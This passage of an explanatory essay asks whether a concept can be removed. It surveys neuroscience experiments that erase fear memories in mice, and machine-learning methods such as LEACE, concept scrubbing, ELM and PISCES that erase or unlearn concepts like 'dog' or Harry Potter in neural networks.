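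The same percentages imply that if a patient has 10,000 concepts of things that can be photographed, each cell would respond to 15 to 45 of them on average.

Quian Quiroga estimates about a million cells per concept, which he regards as an upper limit. The researchers usually showed patients familiar things, which seem to engage more cells than unfamiliar ones. They were also likely to miss the most selective cells, because such a cell fires only when the patient sees the right picture.

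Most of the other concepts a cell responds to will never come up in the experiment. Suppose a cell responds to 20 of a patient's 10,000 concepts, and one of the 20 is among the hundred pictures in a session. If the researchers chose the other 99 pictures at random, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the cell would respond to none of them, and so would appear to respond to only one concept.

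A surgeon who removed DOG from Anna's brain by destroying all its cells would also destroy some cells for other concepts. If each concept had two million cells assigned at random among the billion, TEASPOON would lose about 4,000 of its cells, or 0.2 per cent, and Anna would hardly miss them. But the overlap between the cells for Skywalker and Yoda suggests that the sharing isn't random, so WOLF would probably lose many more. The recordings don't show how many more, and they come from one region of the brain.

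### Does recognition depend on them?

Bowers and others favour selective coding, in which single neurons code for familiar people or things. They complain that critics have often attacked a version nobody held, in which each concept has only one neuron and disappears when that neuron dies. They can also explain the Winfrey cell's weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg, since a cell for one person might respond slightly to someone similar. Barwich replies that their argument shows only that the brain could store concepts this way, not that it does.

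Quian Quiroga and his colleagues take a middle position they call sparse coding, in which small, partly overlapping groups of cells represent concepts. Models of memory provide one argument for it. If Anna runs into her vet in a café just once, she can remember it. A network that represents the vet and the café through many cells that code for small details needs several repetitions to link them, and it tends to mix them up with other people and places. A network with a small group of cells for each needs only a few new connections between the groups.

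If a cell responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, a defender of selective coding can say that it codes for one broader concept, the blonde women in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga thinks that whether to call such cells grandmother cells then becomes a matter of definition. The overlap still matters to Anna's surgeon, because destroying the cell would affect Anna's thoughts about both women, whatever the cell is called.

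The 2001 study of monkeys that sorted trees from other things bears on this dispute, because the computer program hardly needed the most selective neurons. But leaving a cell out of an analysis is very different from destroying it. Suppose one selective cell fires 10 times for a tree and not at all for anything else, while each of four less selective cells fires 6 times for a tree and 4 times for other things. A later stage in the monkey's brain adds up the spikes and treats the picture as a tree if the total is above 25.

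| Cells that contribute | Total for a tree | Total for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 34 | 16 |
| Selective cell left out of the analysis | 24 | 16 |
| Selective cell destroyed, others unaffected | 24 | 16 |
| Selective cell destroyed, others had relied on its input | 16 | 16 |

A program that leaves out the selective cell can use a lower threshold, such as 20, and still sort every picture correctly. The monkey's later stage would still need a total above 25, so after the cell's destruction it would miss every tree, though it might recover if the monkey could learn a lower threshold. If the other four cells had fired more for trees only because the selective cell excited them, no threshold would work. The program's results couldn't reveal this, because the researchers recorded those four cells while the selective one was still alive.

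The opposite error is also possible. A program can use only the recorded cells, so its accuracy may fall when researchers leave one out, even if the animal has thousands more like it.

There is another reason to doubt that destroying the Jennifer Aniston cells in someone's medial temporal lobe would remove her from their mind. H.M. lost much of this region and could still recognise people. Quian Quiroga concludes that the cells are not needed to recognise Aniston or remember who she is, but that they help to form new memories about her, such as having seen her picture in hospital. If he is right, a patient who lost them all would still know who she was, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story would have had to operate on a different part of the brain to remove the concept.

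### Killing the cells that store a fear

The physical trace of a memory is called an engram. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent 30 years looking for one by training rats, often in mazes, and then destroying parts of their cortex. The rats did worse the more cortex he removed, but it made little difference which part. *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) suggests that Lashley may have failed because of the task he chose. Running a maze probably draws on many regions, including some outside the cortex.

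Josselyn's laboratory in Toronto studied a much simpler memory. A mouse hears a tone and receives a mild shock to its feet. Later it freezes when it hears the tone, and researchers measure the share of time it spends motionless. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala, a small region involved in fear, but the researchers still had to find the cells involved.

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009) influenced which cells a fear memory would use, so they didn't have to search for them. A neuron with extra CREB, a protein that switches genes on, is about three times as likely as its neighbours to become active when a mouse learns or recalls a fear. The researchers used a virus to carry the CREB gene into a small fraction of the cells in the lateral amygdala, and then trained the mice.

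The virus also made the infected cells vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. The toxin kills only cells that have a receptor for it, and mice normally have no working receptor. These mice carried a monkey gene for the receptor, but a stretch of DNA in front of the gene kept it switched off. The virus supplied an enzyme that cut this stretch out. When the researchers later injected the toxin, it killed only the infected cells.

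| Cells killed | Time of killing | Fear of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Cells given extra CREB before training | After training | Lost, with no recovery by day 12 |
| A similar number of random cells | After training | Kept |
| Cells given extra CREB before training | Before training | Learned normally |
| Cells given extra CREB only after training | After training | Kept |

The second row shows that the memory did not fail merely because the amygdala had a small lesion. The last row shows that extra CREB does not make a cell important to a memory that already exists. (National Geographic's *Erasing a memory reveals the neurons that encode it* puts the infection after the training, but in Josselyn's account it came first, and the experiment would not have worked otherwise.)

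The size of the effect depended on the training. After weak training, extra CREB improved the mice's memory, and killing the cells removed this improvement entirely. After strong training, extra CREB didn't improve memory, but killing the cells still left the mice freezing very little in tests 2, 5 and 12 days later.

The killing probably spared most of the cells that had been active in the memory. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) reports that about 15 per cent of the neurons in the lateral amygdala were infected. If each was three times as likely as an uninfected cell to join the memory, infected cells made up 0.45/(0.45 + 0.85), or about 35 per cent, of the memory's cells there. Killing the same number of cells at random would have removed about 15 per cent of them. On these rough figures, the memory survived losing 15 per cent of its cells but not 35 per cent,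 though the cells with extra CREB may have contributed more than their numbers suggest.

Mice that don't freeze may still remember. In BBC Science Focus' *Scientists have invented a way to erase bad memories. But should we?*, the neuroscientist Steve Ramirez says the memory "could still be there". In 2022, he and his colleagues made mice lose a fear for months without killing any cells, by activating a pleasant memory while the mice were recalling an unpleasant one. So even a lasting loss of freezing does not prove that a memory is gone. Bickle also describes an experiment in which Yu Zhou and colleagues silenced the cells that had extra CREB instead of killing them. The mice recalled the fear poorly while these cells were silent, and normally once the cells were active again.

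Ramirez, Xu Liu and others had already tried the opposite in 2012. They identified cells in the hippocampus that were active when mice received a shock. When they used light to activate the same cells in a place where nothing bad had ever happened, the mice froze. A patch of Anna's cortex would have to pass the same stimulation test, which researchers can also use after an erasure to check whether any of the memory is left.

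### Two fears in the same cells

Han and colleagues killed whole neurons, which would also damage any other memory that used them. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) tried to remove one of two memories stored in the same cells. They trained mice to fear a 7-kilohertz tone and, five hours later, a 2-kilohertz tone. Memories formed a few hours apart tend to share neurons, and these two memories shared cells in the lateral amygdala. In the auditory cortex, the two tones activated different groups of cells.

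The researchers first tested a way of erasing a single fear. They played the tone to bring the memory back, then injected the amygdala with anisomycin, which stops cells making proteins, and a peptide called tat-beclin. Anisomycin alone only partly reduced the fear, but mice given both substances no longer froze at the tone. The researchers then used light to stimulate the nerve endings that carry signals about the tone into the amygdala. Mice given only anisomycin froze, which showed that the memory was still there, while mice given both substances did not freeze.

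This is better evidence of erasure than a lack of response to a tone, at least for that pathway. In mice that feared two tones, the same method removed only the fear of the tone the researchers had just played.

The second method targeted particular synapses, the junctions between neurons. The mice carried genes that made active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, but only while their food contained no doxycycline, an antibiotic. The researchers withheld the drug before training the mice on the first tone, at 7 kilohertz, and gave it again before training them on the second, so the cells that carried signals about the first tone responded to light and those for the second did not. Flashing light into the amygdala once a second for 15 minutes weakened the synapses that the light-sensitive cells formed there. According to the project's funder, JST (2018), this erased the fear of the first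 tone without affecting the fear of the second.

The groups were small, with ten mice each in the experiment on a single fear, so a slight change in the surviving memory could easily have gone unnoticed. In *Erratum*, Abdou, Shehata and colleagues replaced an image they had printed twice by mistake and reported that the mistake affected neither the counts nor the conclusions.

Two memories can therefore be separated even when they share cells. This was also possible in the memory with four weights, and here it happened in a living brain. But the experiment depended on the two tones activating mostly different cells in the auditory cortex. If the mice had learned to fear two tones so similar that they activated mostly the same cells, weakening the synapses for one would have weakened those for the other. Similarly, an experimenter could cut DOG out of Network A because its makers had given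 each animal its own input units.

The shared cells seem to connect the memories. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* reports that when researchers silenced the cells two memories had in common, one memory no longer triggered the other, but each remained intact. The amount of sharing can also change. *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* reports a 2026 experiment in which mice explored two places seven days apart. When researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex during the second visit, the two memories shared more cells in CA1, an area of the hippocampus. How closely two memories are linked may therefore depend partly on what the rest of the brain was doing when the second one formed.

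### Deleting, preventing and switching off

Reports of memory deletion often describe something other than deletion. *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are* (Burkett, September 2025) discusses a news story that researchers at Tohoku University in Japan could selectively delete traumatic memories, but cites no scientific paper. The story may be based on work by Hiroki Yamao and Ko Matsui, which the university announced in November 2024 in *Saying Goodbye to Traumatic Memories*.

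Yamao and Matsui used light to make astrocytes, cells that surround neurons, more acidic in the amygdala of mice immediately after a mild shock. The mice remembered the shock for a short time but had forgotten it by the next day. When the researchers instead made the astrocytes more alkaline after a strong shock, the mice were still very afraid three weeks later, when untreated mice had begun to forget. These treatments affected whether a lasting memory formed, but did not remove one that the mice had already stored.

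The same is true of Kyoto University's *Life is but a dream* (2021), in which Akihiro Goto used light to block the synaptic strengthening that would have consolidated a memory during sleep. His comparison with the memory-wiping flash in *Men in Black* slightly overstates the result, since the agents in that film erase what people have already seen.

In work published in October 2025, Davide Coda and colleagues came closer to a switch by changing the chemical state of DNA in the cells that held a memory, without altering the genetic code. AZoLifeSciences' *Reversible Epigenetic Switches Influence Memory Formation* (2025) describes this as the first direct demonstration that such a change is both necessary and sufficient to control whether a memory affects behaviour. The result is useful for studying memory, but by the test of durability a reversible switch is a poor way to remove one, because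 a mouse has not lost a memory that an experimenter can switch back on.

### What the mice still had

After Josselyn's mice lost their fear of the tone, the researchers trained them again, and the mice came to fear it as much as mice that had lost random cells. So they could still hear the tone, feel a shock and connect the two. Their brains' representations of the tone and the shock had survived, and only the original connection between them was gone.

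Losing such a connection resembles losing a belief or forgetting an event more than losing a concept. If a surgeon did the same to Anna, she might forget the terrier that bit her, or she might remember the bite but no longer mind it. In experiments, the drug propranolol has dulled people's fear without erasing the memory, and a mouse cannot report whether it has lost the memory or only the fear.

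To remove something more like a concept of the 7-kilohertz tone, an experimenter would have to affect everything the mouse had learned to do with it. She might teach a mouse that the tone means a shock in one room, sugar in another and an open door in a third. She would then destroy the cells that responded to the tone in all three rooms, and check that the mouse had lost all three lessons but still responded correctly to a 6-kilohertz tone. She would also need to check that the mouse could still hear the 7-kilohertz tone, perhaps by seeing whether a sudden loud burst of it made the mouse jump. Even then, Fodor would say she had removed an ability to recognise a sound, which might not amount to a concept.

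The way Anna learned DOG also makes these methods hard to apply. Han and colleagues could steer a fear into chosen cells, and Abdou and colleagues could label the inputs for such a fear, because they knew to the minute when each mouse would learn it. Anna has been learning about dogs since she was a baby, over thousands of encounters, so there was no single moment when anyone could have labelled the cells that now serve the concept.

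## Erasing a concept from a network's activity

A researcher can look for the concept of a dog in an artificial network without knowing when the network learned it. She can feed the network a thousand sentences about dogs and a thousand about other things, record the activity of every unit each time, and look for differences. She can then subtract those differences while the network is running. Concept erasure means changing a network's activity so that nobody can read a chosen concept from it. The weights don't change, so the concept returns when she stops intervening.

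### A direction for DOG

At each layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, one for each unit. We can treat the list as an arrow, or vector, in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further the activity extends in the DOG direction, the more strongly the network represents dogs. (Some concepts need more room. Hues form a circle, for example, which doesn't fit on a single line.)

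A simple way to find the direction is to take the average activity for sentences about dogs and subtract the average for other sentences. The result depends on which other sentences the researcher chooses. If they cover all sorts of subjects, the difference will include much of what dogs share with cats and wolves, such as being animals. If they are all about cats, the difference will include only what distinguishes dogs from cats, and removing it might leave ANIMAL almost unchanged.

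To remove the direction, she projects it out. If *d* is an arrow of length 1 in the DOG direction and *x* is the current activity, the new activity is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

The dot product *x* · *d* measures how far *x* extends in the DOG direction. Subtracting (*x* · *d*)*d* from *x* removes that component and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. If another concept's vector has a cosine of *c* with DOG's, it keeps √(1 − *c*²) of its length.

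| Concept | Cosine with DOG | Length kept |
|---|---|---|
| DOG | 1 | 0 |
| WOLF | 0.9 | 0.436 |
| CAT | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| CAR | 0.1 | 0.995 |

So projection shortens CAT's own vector, whereas subtracting DOG's stored pair from the memory with four weights left CAT's stored share alone.

Projection also changes how the remaining concepts relate to one another. Suppose CAT and WOLF had a cosine of 0.75 before the projection. Their dot product falls to 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.03, and dividing by their new lengths gives a cosine of about 0.11. The network had represented cats and wolves as similar mostly because both were similar to dogs. A holist would say both concepts had changed, while an atomist would ask whether wolves still activate what is left of WOLF. They might, since a later layer may be able to detect WOLF from very little of the original vector.

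### One projection or thirty-five

To check whether the erasure worked, the researcher can train a new classifier to tell from the edited activity which sentences are about dogs. This is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this check into an erasure method called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to detect the concept, project out the direction it relied on, and train another classifier on what remains. They repeat this until new classifiers do little better than guessing. One round is often not enough, because several directions may each carry some of the information.

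Every round also removes something that other concepts may use. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors in two ways, with 35 rounds of this method and with a single projection along the difference between two averages. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well, and it left randomly chosen words with more of their original nearest neighbours.

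Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why a single projection can be enough. Linear classifiers can't detect a concept if the average activity is the same whether or not the concept is present, and they can if the averages differ. Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activity least, as measured by the average squared change. Its formula is

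*x*′ = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activity. *W* rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and *W*<sup>+</sup> reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activity.

Suppose there are only two units, each with an average activity of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Only the first tends to be higher for dogs. If the first unit's activity is 2 and the second's is 1 for some sentence, ordinary projection sets the first to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.6, the best linear prediction of the first unit's activity from the second's. Over many sentences, the average squared change is 0.64 with LEACE and 1 with ordinary projection. The change is larger with ordinary projection because it also removes what the first unit shares with the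 second, which has nothing to do with dogs.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by removing gender from the activity of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guess the person's gender, but their accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### What equal averages leave behind

The theorem guarantees that no linear classifier will do better than one that ignores the activity and always gives the same answer. "Better" here means a lower penalty for errors, which is what a classifier minimises in training. The guarantee holds for every convex penalty, a standard type, but it doesn't cover every way of using the activity.

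Suppose that after the erasure, one unit's activity is always 0 for sentences that are not about dogs. For sentences about dogs, it is 1 three times out of four and −3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, and a linear classifier trained on this unit would make the same guess for every sentence. But if half the sentences are about dogs, guessing "dog" whenever the activity is above 0.5 will be right 87.5 per cent of the time, and guessing "dog" whenever it is not 0 will always be right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about rankings, which can still be informative when the averages are equal.

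The rule "anything other than 0" is nonlinear, but a later layer could use such a rule because networks contain nonlinear steps. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tried to remove such traces by using neural networks as the classifiers and projecting out whatever they relied on. But Belrose and colleagues note that erasers designed against one family of nonlinear classifiers have usually not worked well against others. They suspect that blocking every nonlinear method without damaging the rest of the activity requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the information might be encoded in something like a cipher.

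Averages can also match overall but differ within groups. Suppose a unit's activity averages 1 for dogs indoors, −1 for dogs outdoors and 0 for everything else. If half the dogs are indoors, the average for all dogs is 0, the same as for everything else, but anyone who knows where the scene takes place can use the unit to detect dogs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from a stricter one that applies within each group.

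SPLINCE, another recent method, is designed to limit the damage. It keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the activity and a task that the researcher wants to protect. Someone erasing DOG could use it to protect the ability to detect wolves, but only if she identified that ability in advance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) shows that LEACE and SPLINCE are special cases of a more general scheme.

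### Whether the network uses what it encodes

A classifier may be able to detect dogs from activity that the network never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a network uses a property by erasing it from the activity and checking whether the network then does its ordinary task worse. They found that a property can be easy for a classifier to read even if the network doesn't use it to predict words.

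The answer also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection damaged the network's predictions most at layer 6, but LEACE hardly affected them before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Nullspace projection, the older method, had probably pointed to the wrong layer because it removed so much else.

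Erasing a concept from one layer does not prevent later layers from recomputing it. If a researcher erased DOG from layer 5, layer 6 might recover it from BARK and LEASH, or from the word "dog" earlier in the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore also tried erasing parts of speech from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer, pass the edited activity to the second, fit another eraser there, and so on. Erasers fitted to the unedited network might not work, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

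Belrose and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, by its error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The error was 0.69 both with no erasure and after they removed random directions. Scrubbing with LEACE raised it to 1.73, so the model relied heavily on parts of speech. A cruder method that also equalises the averages raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone (2.90). With only the cruder method, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech. But a noun can be about almost anything, so we can learn little about DOG from these results, and they call for tests on much narrower concepts.

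### Removing the layout from a dax

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests for networks that recognise images. They invented 18 kinds of picture, each combining a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, has clean ovals in a horizontal layout. They then asked four questions about five networks.

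The first question was whether a network's labels depended on the right features of the picture, as Fodor's requirement that concepts apply to things in the world suggests they should. They did on the standard pictures, with about 98 per cent accuracy. The second question was whether a feature such as VERTICAL had the same representation in different kinds of picture. A linear detector trained on one kind of picture for each layout was right about 75 per cent of the time on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and training on more kinds improved its accuracy.

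Lovering and Pavlick used one round of nullspace projection to erase layout from a network's activity, then checked whether detectors could still find the shape and the outline. They mostly could, while detection of layout fell to around chance. When the detectors had trained on only a few kinds of picture, erasing one feature sometimes made the others harder to detect.

The fourth test was whether these representations caused the network's behaviour, as Fodor also requires. If they did, erasing layout should have made the network confuse a dax with a picture that differed only in layout. All five networks failed because they still told such pictures apart far better than chance. Further rounds of projection made the networks worse at everything, including the abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

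So the labels did not depend on the part of the activity that the layout detectors used. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have represented a dax as a whole, alongside its parts, and used only the whole to choose a label. Fodor could hardly accept this for a complex concept, since he thinks such a concept literally contains its parts. But the eraser removes only linear information, and Lovering and Pavlick ran it for just one round, so the networks may have used layout information that it missed. Either way, a researcher who stopped at the third test would have reported a clean removal, even though the networks could still do everything the removal should have prevented.

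### A place reserved for red

All these methods look for a concept in a network after training, when the concept's representation may already be mixed with others. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose a direction before training, then used training to push a concept's representation towards it.

Their network compresses the red, green and blue values of a colour into a vector of length 1 with four or five dimensions, and is trained to reproduce the original colour from that vector. During training, they labelled only about 83 of 96,064 examples "red". One penalty applied when the vector for a labelled example pointed away from the first dimension. A second penalty kept different colours from crowding together, but training did not otherwise specify their arrangement.

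The researchers removed red in two ways. They projected out its direction while the network was running, using the same formula as for DOG, and they permanently set the weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The table shows the increase in average squared error for each colour.

| Colour | Direction projected out | Weights zeroed | Weights zeroed, dimension reserved for red |
|---|---|---|---|
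| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reproducing red as a middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and as a random colour 0.33 on average, so both methods removed red almost completely. But zeroing the weights damaged cyan as much as red, because nothing had stopped the network from using the first dimension for cyan too. In a second version, the researchers penalised every colour for using that dimension early in training, and later let red use it. They could then delete red without measurable harm to cyan.

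According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, projecting out red also somewhat increased the error for similar colours such as orange. The error rose with the square of a colour's similarity to red. If the same rule held for the animals, the error for CAT would be 64 per cent of the error for DOG, and the error for CAR would be 1 per cent of it. Purple was unaffected even though its RGB code includes some red, so the network had lost the colour red but could still use red as an ingredient.

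This is the cleanest removal in any of these experiments, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers trained 60 networks for each experiment and reported results from one chosen for its selectivity. Across all the runs, deleting the weights was less reliably selective than projection. The network only reproduced colours, so it had no beliefs about red things that could help to restore red. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the deletion may leave structural traces that might reveal what is missing, such as unusually small values before the network rescales its vectors to length 1. In a language model, attention might also bring a concept back from earlier words in the text.

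### The hummingbird that barks

Language models use attention heads to carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each head adds a vector to a running total that passes from layer to layer. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) looked for the heads that add most to a given concept. They measured the cosine between each head's vector and the concept's direction, averaged it over roughly a hundred texts, and kept the highest-scoring heads. In a small Google model with 208 heads, they chose five for "dog".

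They then reversed the sign of what those five heads contributed and asked the model which animal barks. It named the hummingbird and added that butterflies can make a barking sound when excited.

Reversing a contribution does more than remove it, so this result doesn't show that the model lost DOG and kept BARK. Suppose that the five heads add 3 to the evidence for "dog" and everything else adds 1. Silencing the heads would leave a total of 1, but reversing them gives −2, so the model would avoid the word even if the rest of the network still represented dogs perfectly well. A single answer about barking can't show whether the rest of the network still represented them.

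The same operation on "San Francisco" also had wider effects. Asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. Su and colleagues suspect that the direction they used mixed the city with related geography. They tried the operation on four concepts but could measure its effect on a large scale only for "French", where the reversal cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85.35 to 1.66 per cent. However, the model may still have understood the French questions it answered in English.

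Su and colleagues also tested an image-recognition model, where they could measure collateral damage. Reversing three heads reduced accuracy on a chosen label to zero, while average accuracy across all labels stayed fairly high. The damage varied between labels, and they think it was worse for things similar to the chosen one. A good average could therefore hide a serious loss for WOLF, as with the network that lost its bed unit.

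### Naming Spanish and writing it

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model can put into words. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models, they found the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call the sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are active in the J-space at any point in a text, and it explains at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

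One of their experiments separates different uses of the same concept. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence.

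The researchers also removed the ten most active of these directions at each point in the text, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model still wrote fluently, and that it judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summarising and writing rhymes than a much smaller intact model. Because this operation removes many concepts at once, it shows what such representations do as a group, but not whether DOG could be removed on its own.

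Swapping one concept for another often failed. In the best-known example, exchanging "France" for "China" did change the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The method is also less reliable for concepts whose names take more than one token.

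Other results show that later layers can rebuild a concept. When a question requires an unstated step, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider, the model represents that step partly inside the J-space and mostly outside it. Swapping only the part outside changed the answer as intended in 28 per cent of trials. When Gurnee and colleagues also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the swap worked in only 6 per cent. Most of its effect came from later layers using the altered activity to write the new concept into the J-space. Erasing a concept only from the J-space at one layer could therefore fail, because later layers might use the remaining activity to write it back.

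Whether the Spanish swap affected the concept SPANISH depends on what counts as a concept. If only representations for deliberate thought count, as in the Open Encyclopedia, the swap replaced the concept and left intact a representation that only guides the writing. Much of the concept remained if any use of information about Spanish also counts. Anna would be in a similar position if she stepped carefully over the spaniel on the stairs but had no idea, when asked, what kind of animal it was.

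## Removing a concept from a network's weights

A graded holist expects the loss of DOG to damage WOLF more than TEASPOON. Researchers can test something close to this by unlearning, which changes a trained network's weights to remove chosen knowledge. The change stays in the model, unlike an erasure from the network's activity. Several of these experiments have tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, a convenient target because language models contain a lot of information about him and not much other knowledge depends on it.

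### Training a model to write like a novice

A person who has never heard of Harry Potter can still write good English and make a guess at the name of his owl. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, try to put a language model in this position. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), relies on the fact that a model's prediction of the next word depends on who seems to be writing. It has four steps:

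1. The researchers collect text about the target. For Harry Potter, they took 3,000 passages from the novels, each of up to 700 characters.
2. They run the original model on each passage with no introduction, with one that presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and with one that presents the writer as a novice.
3. For each possible next word, they multiply the original probability by the novice's probability and divide by the expert's. They then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Raising the novice-to-expert ratio to a higher power makes the erasure stronger.
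4. They train a small set of adjustments to the weights in the model's early layers until its predictions match the new probabilities.

Suppose that a passage has reached the name of Harry's owl, and that the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Novice ÷ expert | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 75% | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 12.5% |
| Oscar | 5% | 14% | 2% | 7 | 17.5% |
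| Any other word | 20% | 56% | 8% | 7 | 70% |

This formula gives "Hedwig" a lower probability than the novice does, so it can train a model to avoid the right answer instead of just removing the knowledge.

Training on these probabilities alone would ruin the model, so ELM also trains it to keep its original predictions on other text. Small models need further training to stay fluent when somebody asks about the missing subject. Gandikota and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from a model with seven billion weights. The model then scored 56.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Without the training on other text, it scored 23.6 per cent, which is about what guessing would give (25 per cent). So the rest of a model's knowledge survives largely because ELM trains the model to keep it, and knowledge that the other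 text doesn't cover may be less protected.

In the Harry Potter experiment, the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 and compared ELM with two older methods, RMU and WhoIsHarryPotter. RMU pushes the model's activity towards random directions whenever the input is about the target. WhoIsHarryPotter trains the model on altered text.

| Version of the model | Harry Potter quiz | MMLU | Perplexity of its answers |
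|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |

The quiz offered four choices, so guessing would score 25 per cent. ELM removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, more than the other methods did, though the researchers say that RMU might have done better with a more thorough search for settings. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. Low perplexity suggests that the writing is fluent but doesn't show that it makes sense, and the researchers concede that ELM's output sometimes doesn't.

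MMLU is a weak test of specificity here because questions about subjects like law and chemistry are unlikely to reveal damage to knowledge related to Harry Potter. The Harry Potter experiment included no questions about other fiction. When Gandikota and colleagues removed knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, they did test closely related exam subjects, and accuracy fell slightly.

### Editing one feature at a time

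PISCES, the method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, changes particular weights directly instead of training the whole model towards a new behaviour. It works on the units that researchers believe store much of a language model's factual knowledge. Like an attention head, each unit adds a vector to the model's running total, but a unit's vector always points along the same line. A single vector may promote several unrelated concepts, so deleting the unit would remove too much. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret.

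1. A program lists the words that each feature promotes or suppresses most, and picks out features that match the target. A person then makes the final choice, usually in under a minute. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature that promoted variants of "Greek" and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Spaniards and Tajikistan.
2. The autoencoder rewrites every unit's vector as features. The researchers select the vectors in which a target feature is strong, compared with its highest value in any unit.
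3. They replace that feature's value with a large negative one, leave the other features alone, convert the result back into a vector and put it into the model.

Suppose one unit's vector contains 2 parts Harry Potter and 1 part railway stations, and the highest Harry Potter value in any unit is 4. If the researchers select every vector with at least 40 per cent of the highest value, this one qualifies. An edit of strength 4 changes its Harry Potter value to −16 and leaves its railway stations value at 1.

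The researchers tried strengths from 4 to 50, so even the weakest edit makes a unit oppose Harry Potter four times as strongly as any unit had promoted him. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs, but a large negative value can also suppress them. Reversing five attention heads made a model say that hummingbirds bark. Similarly, a model edited by PISCES might avoid Harry Potter while other parts of it still represent him. PISCES doesn't change the attention heads, which may also store some knowledge.

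The researchers removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two models, and compared PISCES with four other methods. They asked 50 open questions about each concept and had another language model mark the answers. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* or Marvel for Harry Potter. This table gives the averages over the eleven concepts for the three best methods, as percentages of each model's original score.

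| Model and method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 2, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.1, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
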